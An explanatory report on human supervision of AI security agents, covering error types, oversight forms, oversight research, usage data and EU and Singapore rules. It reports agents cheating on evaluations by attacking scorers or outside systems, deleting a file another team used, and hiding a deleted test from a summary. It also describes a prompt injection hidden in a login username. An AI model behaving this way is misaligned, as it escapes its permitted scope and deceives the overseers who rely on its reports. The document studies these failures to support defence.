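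An agent's success rate can include tasks that people helped it complete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI data from earlier in 2026 in which people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A company that ran agents without those interventions could not expect the same success rate.

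The 79 per cent figure comes from monitoring a training run, which resembles watching a network but has no intruder trying to look normal. Tests on security work are more relevant to a SOC manager. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used 25 simulated incidents with 229 questions, plus 135 alerts that an agent had to sort into real attacks and false alarms. The incidents included ransomware, phishing and a compromised Linux server, and the agent could use and install forensic tools.

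The researchers took the incidents from training sites for junior analysts and removed hints. For example, they replaced a question about which address was responsible for a port scan (a search for open entry points on a machine) with one about whether there was any evidence of a scan. The original question would have revealed to the agent that an attack had taken place, which a real analyst has to establish.

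Among the 11 models tested, recent ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex incidents, but still had much room for improvement. Stronger models have since appeared, so these results probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. The test is also easier than real work because it assumes that all the evidence is intact and accessible, whereas a real intruder may have deleted the logs.

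Accuracy on alerts can also mislead. If 10 alerts in 1,000 are real, an agent that dismisses all 1,000 is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every attack. A buyer needs to know how many of the 10 real alerts an agent would catch.

### Errors from a changed environment

An agent can repeat what worked in testing and still be wrong because the network has changed. Agents trained by reinforcement learning are especially prone to this error. For example, an agent from the second CAGE contest has inputs and actions for thirteen particular computers. If a fourteenth were added, the agent couldn't observe it until its owner redesigned and retrained the agent.

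An agent can also fail in subtler ways on a network of the same size. It can earn a high reward in training by learning the simulated attackers' preset path. It may then clean the machine that the simulated attacker always reaches next, even when a real intruder has gone elsewhere. This helps explain why Dotterrer and colleagues found that such agents do poorly on unfamiliar networks, and why a contest score is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a hospital's network. The relevant test would score the same agent, without retraining, on networks and attackers that its builders kept out of training.

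Language-model agents depend less on a fixed layout. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models lost little accuracy when the researchers renamed fields or changed date formats. They caution that they tried only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice. They also describe an agent that receives an error from a search service and concludes that there is nothing to find. The same mistake could be dangerous in a SOC, where an agent looking for other uses of the clerk's password may report that there were none because the log server timed out.

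An analyst who reads only "no other logins found" cannot tell whether the search finished or which machines it covered. The analyst also needs to know about recent changes to the network. If 400 laptops opened the same new connection an hour after a software update, the update is a more likely cause than 400 separate intrusions, but the analyst needs the update schedule to make that connection.

### Errors from an incomplete goal

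People rarely write down everything they want from a task. When they ask an agent to free disk space, they assume it will not delete files that colleagues need. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security start-up Gray Swan in which an agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent succeeded in freeing space, but it did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

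That test is part of a set of 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest rate that Faisal reports. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

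The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, even among models from the same developer. But the percentages are averages over Gray Swan's scenarios, and a company's own tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. If those tasks resembled the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about eight times in 1,000 tasks.

Stating the missing condition does not always solve the problem. AISI gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by leaving that scope or doing something the rules forbid. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates for five models, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for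 OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the machine they were running on or the software that scored them. AISI used a language model to find these attempts, and it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. AISI had misconfigured one exercise, which made it impossible to solve. The model attempting it wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

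*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) mentions another agent, internal to OpenAI, that broke into a live database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation.

In all these cases, a reviewer who saw only the result would have missed the problem. They would see free disk space but not who owned the deleted file, or a correct answer but not whether the agent worked it out or stole it. A useful check covers what the agent touched outside its task. For the shared store, that means checking who has recently used each file before the agent deletes it. AISI's alert came from intrusion monitoring that did not depend on the exercise's score.

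### Errors from hostile or misleading input

A defence agent spends much of its time reading material that an attacker may have written. For example, when someone tries to log in to a server, the server records the username they enter. Instead of a name, an attacker could enter an instruction telling any AI system that reads the log to treat the attacker's IP address as part of an approved security test. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. The attack works if the model follows the instruction instead of treating it as evidence.

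An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, by logging in with a real password during office hours or planting signs of an attack on a healthy machine. A defence agent that isolates machines without asking a human could then cause the disruption itself. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign misled its own agent by telling it that it was working for a security firm.

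Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards with prompt injections and other attacks. In a November 2026 contest with 24 models, attacks succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. Even the lower rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker, because software can easily make 1,000 attempts and only one needs to succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of success after about 230 tries and a 95 per cent chance after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and a model that blocks one version of a trick may block them all. The contest covered several kinds of attack, so its rates do not apply directly to injected log entries.

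Rabanser and colleagues measured ordinary variation and accidental faults, so their reliability scores don't cover these attacks. An agent could be highly consistent in their tests and still follow a planted instruction every time.

To catch such an error, a person has to know who could have written each piece of evidence. An agent might report that the log confirms an approved test when the confirmation is only text that the suspect typed as a username. The agent's summary can leave out that detail, so the analyst needs to see the original entry and check it against a source the attacker does not control, such as a phone call to the team that approves tests.

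### False reports of success

An agent may report success when it has failed. Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, studied this in records of about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that the tests were converted. It recorded the deletion in its working notes but left it out of its final summary.

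A language model scored the sessions against written rules that people had reviewed. It counted a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. Severe cases of overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, appeared in 1.8 per cent of the sessions from a public collection and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own. Severe cases of agents weakening tests or reviews without permission appeared in 1.9 per cent of the public sessions and almost none of Transluce's.

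A team running 500 sessions a week would see nine severe cases of overselling each week at the higher rate and one every two weeks at the lower rate. The rates may differ because the tasks, users or models differed. Zhang warns against using the data to rank models, because each model was used in a different, non-random set of sessions.

Agents do not reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

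An agent can give an incomplete report without cheating. After isolating the clerk's laptop, it could truthfully report that the command succeeded but omit that it never checked whether the thief was using the password elsewhere. An analyst would reasonably assume the incident was closed.

Evidence that an agent succeeded therefore has to come from something other than the agent's account. In Zhang's example, comparing the test files before and after would have shown the missing test. For the laptop, an analyst could check the network's traffic records to see whether the copying had stopped, and the login server to see whether the password still worked. People can miss hidden defects even when they have the right evidence.

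### Whether better models will make checking unnecessary

Unless a model is perfectly accurate, it matters whether its failures are predictable and how much damage they do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never erred would need no checking, but they consider this irrelevant in practice. Models keep improving, but in their view current ones are far from perfect, and people keep giving them harder work.

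Some tasks need less checking than others. If an agent wrongly ranks one alert in 10,000 and the SOC can correct the order at any time, checking every ranking would waste a person's time. Newer models in the Princeton tests were also better calibrated and broke fewer rules, which favours less checking. But AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects how often it tries, so buyers cannot assume that a more capable version will cheat less.

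Rarer errors are also harder to find. Suppose an agent isolates 10,000 machines in a year and an analyst reviews 500 of those decisions at random. If 100 decisions were wrong, the sample will contain about five. If only one was wrong, the analyst has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. Rare errors are also hard to rule out before deployment. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, under conditions like those in actual use.

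A lower error rate does not guarantee less harm. Expected damage depends on the number of actions, the share that go wrong and the damage each error does. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors, and its owner responds by letting it isolate servers as well as laptops. If the average error now does 20 times as much damage, the expected damage doubles. Similarly, AISI argues that more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect, so the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

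If agents reliably identified their own doubtful cases, people could review only those. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, this ability, called discrimination, generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the more open-ended ones, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. Investigating an unfamiliar intrusion is more like the open-ended tasks. Until agents can flag their own likely errors on such work, a SOC has to choose what to review by other criteria, such as how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

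## Forms of human supervision and what makes them effective

A security operations centre that has chosen which of an agent's actions to check must also decide when an analyst reviews them and what the agent does if the analyst never responds. If the agent is about to isolate a payroll clerk's laptop at 3 a.m., there may be no analyst watching, so the rule for what happens without a response can matter as much as the analyst's judgement.

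### Four forms of supervision

Approval before action, or "human in the loop", requires the agent to wait until a person accepts a proposed action. Supervision with a veto, or "on the loop", lets the agent act while a person watches and can interrupt. Review afterwards, or "out of the loop", means people learn of actions only after the agent has taken them. An agent can also pause on its own to ask a question or request permission. The table applies these forms to the payroll case.

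| Form | What the analyst sees | When | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A request to isolate the laptop, with the agent's evidence | Before the laptop goes offline | The laptop stays online and the copying continues |
| Supervision with a veto | A live list of the agent's steps, or notice of the next one | While the agent works | The agent isolates the laptop |
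| Review afterwards | A record of the night's actions | The next morning | The laptop stays offline, and the agent does the same in the next such case |
| Stop started by the agent | A question, such as whether the clerk is travelling | When the agent rates its own doubt as high enough | The agent waits, or follows a fallback that its developers chose |

If an agent needs approval to isolate a machine and nobody answers, a wrong isolation is prevented but a real thief can carry on. If the agent can act unless someone vetoes it, a missing response lets it stop the thief but also lets a wrong isolation go ahead. A SOC that expects slow answers therefore has to judge which error would do more harm. It might let the agent isolate a clerk's laptop unless someone objects, but make it wait for approval before isolating a server that a hospital's operating theatres depend on.

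Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent it, but can still limit the harm if the analyst can reconnect the laptop or correct the agent's instructions before the next case. It cannot bring back files that have left the network.

When the agent decides whether to stop and ask a person, people never see the cases in which it is confident and wrong. For example, an agent that mistook a planted log entry for proof that a security test was approved would have no reason to ask anyone about it. These stops can therefore only supplement the other forms of supervision.

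Products often combine several forms of supervision. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe some of these products in a report on managing AI agents, a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. The option to edit gives an analyst more control than a yes or no. The analyst could block the one outside address that is receiving the files and leave the payroll running, instead of having to choose between isolating the laptop and letting the theft continue.

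The same report recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Reversal needs its own mechanism because switching off the payroll agent after it has isolated the laptop leaves the laptop offline.

### A veto window, a standing permission and twenty agents

Suppose the agent announces that it will isolate the laptop in 30 seconds unless someone objects. An analyst who is reading the screen can veto the action, provided that 30 seconds is long enough to decide. An analyst who glances at the screen once every five minutes will see only about one notice in ten before its window closes and can only review the other nine actions afterwards. If the SOC changed the setting so that the action lapsed after 30 seconds without an answer, the agent would need approval before acting, with a 30-second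 deadline.

Many agents let an analyst answer a request with "always allow". With that one decision, the analyst approves a whole class of future actions, most of them in circumstances that nobody has yet seen. The agent then takes those actions without asking, so the analyst can at most watch them or review them afterwards. How much control the analyst gives up depends on the rule's wording. Always allowing searches of the login records risks little, but always allowing the agent to isolate machines also lets it isolate the hospital's servers, even if the analyst was thinking only of laptops. A company that later counts all those isolations as "approved by a human" overstates how many decisions a person made.

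Suppose one person watches twenty agents, each of which takes one action a minute. That is 1,200 actions an hour, or one every three seconds. If a proper check takes two minutes, the person can check 30 actions an hour, or 2.5 per cent. The rest go ahead unchecked, even though the person has a stop button for all twenty agents. A filter that shows only unusual actions would make the job feasible, but supervision would then depend on which actions the filter selects.

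### The premises behind "a person is in the loop"

People often argue that a person is in the loop, so the person will stop harmful actions. The conclusion follows only with several further premises:

1. The harmful action comes before the person while there is still time to prevent or undo the harm.
2. The person has the relevant facts and recognises the harm.
3. The person is alert and free to follow their own judgement.
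4. The person wants to stop the harm.
5. The person's decision takes effect.

If any one premise fails, the harm gets through. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises holds in 90 per cent of the cases in which the ones before it held. The person then stops 59 per cent of harmful actions, so a process with no glaring weakness can still miss about four in ten.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

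Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. An analyst's ability to reject an action is a pseudo-option if the agent can then reach the same result with another credential. A real option can also become useless if there is too little time to use it.

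Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The knowledge does not have to be complete. An analyst can rightly refuse to isolate the laptop without understanding how the language model produced its verdict, if they know that the clerk really is working from a hotel and that the "stolen" files are going to the company's own backup service.

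A person with self-control can choose any available action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Acting on reflex does not necessarily mean a lack of self-control, since Sterz and colleagues regard a worker who slams a stop button to save a coworker as having made a real decision.

Fitting intentions, the least technical of the four conditions, are easy for a buyer of security software to overlook. The supervisor must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. An analyst whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly has a reason to accept the agent's verdicts. If analysts must write a report whenever they overrule the agent but not when they agree with it, some will approve a doubtful isolation to avoid explaining themselves. Having to explain decisions can also make people more careful,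 so a SOC would do better to ask for reasons in a sample of approvals as well as rejections.

The four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as necessary because the definition must cover both factory robots and university admissions. But it leaves open the hardest practical question, which is how much an analyst must know to approve the shutdown of a server. The definition also rests on conceptual argument, and only a measured catch rate, the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop, can show whether a particular analyst with a particular screen has enough of all four.

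Some research has begun to connect the conditions for effective oversight to people's experience. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. The experiment measured what participants felt, which may differ from what they could have prevented. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the conditions to job design, and suggests that designers cannot rule out bad intentions among overseers but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating.

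*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out a conflict of roles: the person who supervises an agent is usually also the person who wants the task finished. This user must pursue a goal, grant permissions, judge each step and foresee its consequences, often with a screen that shows the agent's activity in whatever form suits its developers. Vendors and guidelines tell users to review and double-check, but according to the paper, users have almost no effective way to do so. This is a position paper, and its sweeping judgement of current products is open to dispute, but the conflict of roles is harder to dispute. Separating the roles would address it directly. One analyst could run the agent while another, with no stake in finishing quickly, approved its riskiest actions.

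### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

If supervision often fails, requiring it may be worse than having no requirement, because the rule may persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Green (2021) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, based on 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight guidance documents, and ten documents about two controversial tools that score people for risk.

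The documents take three approaches. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion to overrule it, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds flaws in all three. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people overrule the machine in the right cases, and most of the evidence suggests that they do not. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions did overrule risk-scoring tools, but frequently to detain people whom the tools would have recommended releasing. None of the documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely.

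Green argues that such rules also do harm by giving officials and the public a false sense of security and by shifting accountability from the leaders who adopted an algorithm to the frontline staff who operate it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but it let judges consult the tool in sentencing because they could overrule it. Green thinks the court should have addressed those concerns directly. If a tool is so unreliable that people must keep overruling it, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

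The same reasoning could lead a hospital to buy a defence agent that wrongly isolates one machine in ten. The vendor points out that an analyst approves every isolation, so the board stops worrying about the error rate. But the board has no basis for its confidence unless someone has measured how many wrong isolations analysts catch.

Green's evidence applies only partly to security. It comes mostly from algorithms that score people, where the right answer may be unknowable at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A security analyst, by contrast, can sometimes settle a question within minutes by checking which program is copying files. There is also contrary evidence from Green's own field. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People can therefore oversee algorithms usefully in some settings,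 and the disagreement is over whether a rule may assume this without a test.

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes other than catching errors. Sterz and colleagues list accountability, liability, trust and human autonomy among them. If an agent shuts down the wrong server and a hospital cancels an operation as a result, the patient is owed an explanation, and a language model cannot be disciplined, sued or voted out of office. An approval step that catches only a modest share of errors might still be worth keeping if it establishes who made the decision and obliges that person to give reasons. It may also make the system more legitimate to the people it affects, who may object to a machine making the final decision about them, however accurate the machine is.

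This reply works well for people with real authority. A head of security who decides which machines the agent may isolate, and who can withdraw that permission, is the right person to answer for the result. The reply is much weaker for a night-shift analyst who can only accept or reject requests. Green's original complaint applies here, because if the public takes the analyst's click as proof that someone was in control, the approval step makes the system seem more legitimate than it is.

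Green would still allow agencies to use algorithms with human oversight, but only after two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The proposal would then need public review and approval. A private company has no equivalent of democratic approval, but it can adopt the first stage by testing its analysts on a set of correct and incorrect isolation requests before it relies on their oversight.

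### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the system's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. This made the accident much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the designers had left out the indicator the operators needed, and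 managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, who sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, was looking down shortly before the impact. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish doubts that the safety driver's job was reasonable, because it was already known from aviation that people perform badly when they have to take over from a machine at the last moment in an emergency.

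Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. On this view, moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident attracts attention at once and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

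An approval button can make an analyst appear solely responsible for a failure that other people helped cause. Suppose an agent asks to disconnect a server that the company's inventory lists as a test machine. The analyst approves, but the server actually runs a hospital's appointments. The log records the analyst's name and the time of the click, but not who let the inventory go out of date, who gave the agent permission to disconnect servers, or who decided that one analyst could handle 60 requests an hour.

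Elish chose a few well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern and focused on public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, so the cases do not show how often the pattern occurs or how courts would rule. Human operators can also be at fault. The operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, and a safety driver who ignores the road still bears some blame even if the software's failures were worse.

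The definition of effective oversight by Sterz and colleagues can help separate fair from unfair blame. They hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Effective oversight requires the same three things plus fitting intentions. An analyst who could not fairly be blamed for approving a harmful action therefore could not have been relied on to stop it. If a company defends its analyst after an incident by saying that nobody could have recognized the harm from the screen, it also admits that its approval step was not a safeguard. Several people can be responsible for the same harm, so finding that the analyst knew enough to object would not excuse the manager who set the workload. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this moral account as a statement of the law.

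### How people supervise agents in practice

Until recently, little was known about which forms of supervision people choose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources, Claude Code and the company's public API. Anthropic can follow a session in Claude Code, its coding agent, from beginning to end. On the API, which customers use to connect their own software to its models, it sees only single tool calls, such as an instruction to edit a file or send a message.

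By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms above, they switch from approval before action to supervision with a veto.

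The figures are consistent with that reading but do not prove it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approval. The data on experience also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged almost five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start. The rise in both averages also does not show that the same people who stopped approving actions were watching them instead.

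How often users interrupt an agent is also a poor measure of how often they catch harmful actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent of cases, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users had received enough help to continue alone (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of these categories is specifically about preventing it, and the study does not count the harmful actions that users missed.

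Claude also stopped itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarify a vague request (13 per cent), ask for missing credentials or access (12 per cent) and seek approval before an action (11 per cent). Anthropic treats these stops as a useful kind of oversight and trains its models to make them, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The increase in questions on harder tasks suggests that the model responds to difficulty in general, but does not show that it asks in the particular cases where it is about to make a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues found that ability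 uneven across recent models.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude itself classified which sessions had succeeded.

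Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

Human involvement was lower on more complex tasks. It appeared in 87 per cent of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent of calls on high-complexity tasks, such as autonomously finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

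The 73 per cent is an upper bound on human involvement, and it does not mean that people approved 73 per cent of actions. Claude labelled the data, which privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting by hand. In the checks Anthropic could make, Claude was almost always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without anyone steering it, as when an agent moderates a customer's message. Claude could also miss human involvement, because a customer may review results later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

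All the data come from one company's models over a few months. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and agents that take many small steps count for more in the sample. Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the riskiest, including apparent credential thefts, were security tests. The study is therefore good evidence that supervision changes form as people gain experience with a coding agent, but weak evidence about how a SOC supervises an agent on a live network. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it and restore the old version if it fails, whereas an analyst who lets an agent disconnect the wrong server learns of the mistake from the people who were using it.

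Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, because it expects them to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in less friction, and the study did not compare the harm that occurred under approval and under monitoring. Its recommendation that rules focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively is easier to accept, and is close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by effectiveness.

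### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, largely takes that approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that supply high-risk AI systems) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Providers must build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

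As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies; stay aware of automation bias; interpret its output correctly; disregard, override or reverse that output; and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it oneself.

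The article prescribes a form of supervision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In other cases, a provider could comply by requiring human approval before a dangerous function acts and letting a person veto a milder one.

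Sterz and colleagues compared the article with their four conditions. The powers to override and stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law regulates actions rather than intentions. They also criticise the article's list for mixing a concrete stop button with vague demands for understanding, and for including automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. The list also omits the system's inputs, which matter for a defence agent that reads logs an attacker may have written.

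The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14 focuses on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it will be hard to enforce. A provider can display a warning on every approval screen, but the deployer decides how many requests an analyst must review per shift. However, Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that their overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

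Most cyber defence agents appear to fall outside these rules. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but its explanatory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). For example, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists as out of scope an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions.

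That example only raises alerts and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. An agent with permission to disconnect a control computer could cut off the power by mistake. Its purpose would still be cybersecurity, which suggests exclusion, but the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety, so the agent might be included. The Commission's guidelines on this were still in draft when McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* described them, so a grid operator could not yet rely on either answer.

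Providers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and procedures. The standards will tell providers how they can comply, but Sterz and colleagues point out that following them only creates a presumption of compliance, so courts may still have to decide what "effectively overseen" means.

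### The Singapore principle and graduated autonomy

The Singapore Consensus of July 2026 directly addresses agents, including those used for security, but is not binding. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including AI developers, government institutes and academics. The companion report by Bengio and colleagues sets out ten principles for managing agents, and the last is human oversight.

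The report starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action in a long and complex task, so they should decide at defined points, which the deployer chooses based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, they can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help them. The report cites Singapore's own framework for agents, which names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Isolating a clerk's laptop at 3 a.m. might meet none of these triggers on an ordinary night, but it could count as high-stakes on the night before payday, when wages are due at six.

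The principle also allows the points of approval to change. Under what the report calls graduated autonomy, a deployer relaxes approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is partly because developers report approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop examining them.

How much freedom an agent's good record justifies depends on the record's length and on who kept it. Even 500 isolations in a row without a mistake are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 60 in 10,000. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform with a new model, on a new network or against an attacker who has begun to target it.

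Before relaxing the rules on an agent, a SOC would need to check the agent's record independently of the analysts' approvals. If the analysts accepted 499 of the agent's last 500 requests, the agent may have been right almost every time, or the analysts may have stopped checking. The SOC would need to use network records and ask the clerks themselves to establish which of the 500 laptops an intruder had really entered.

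## Attention: why people approve what they should stop

Analysts' attention to an agent's requests fades for several reasons, though hardly any analysts decide to stop checking them. A remedy that works for one reason may do nothing for another.

### Five terms for failing attention

Researchers and security staff use five terms for these failures, often loosely.

| Term | The person's job | What goes wrong | Main cause |
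|---|---|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Watch for a rare event | The person misses more events as the watch goes on | Long, uneventful watching |
| Complacency | Keep an eye on a machine while doing other work | The person seldom looks at what the machine is doing | The machine usually copes, and the other work needs attention |
| Automation bias | Decide with the help of a machine's verdict | The person accepts the verdict in place of a check | Accepting takes less effort than checking |
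| Alert fatigue | Investigate alerts | The person dismisses a real alert or never opens it | Most earlier alerts were false |
| Approval fatigue | Answer an agent's requests for permission | The person accepts a harmful request | Most earlier requests were harmless |

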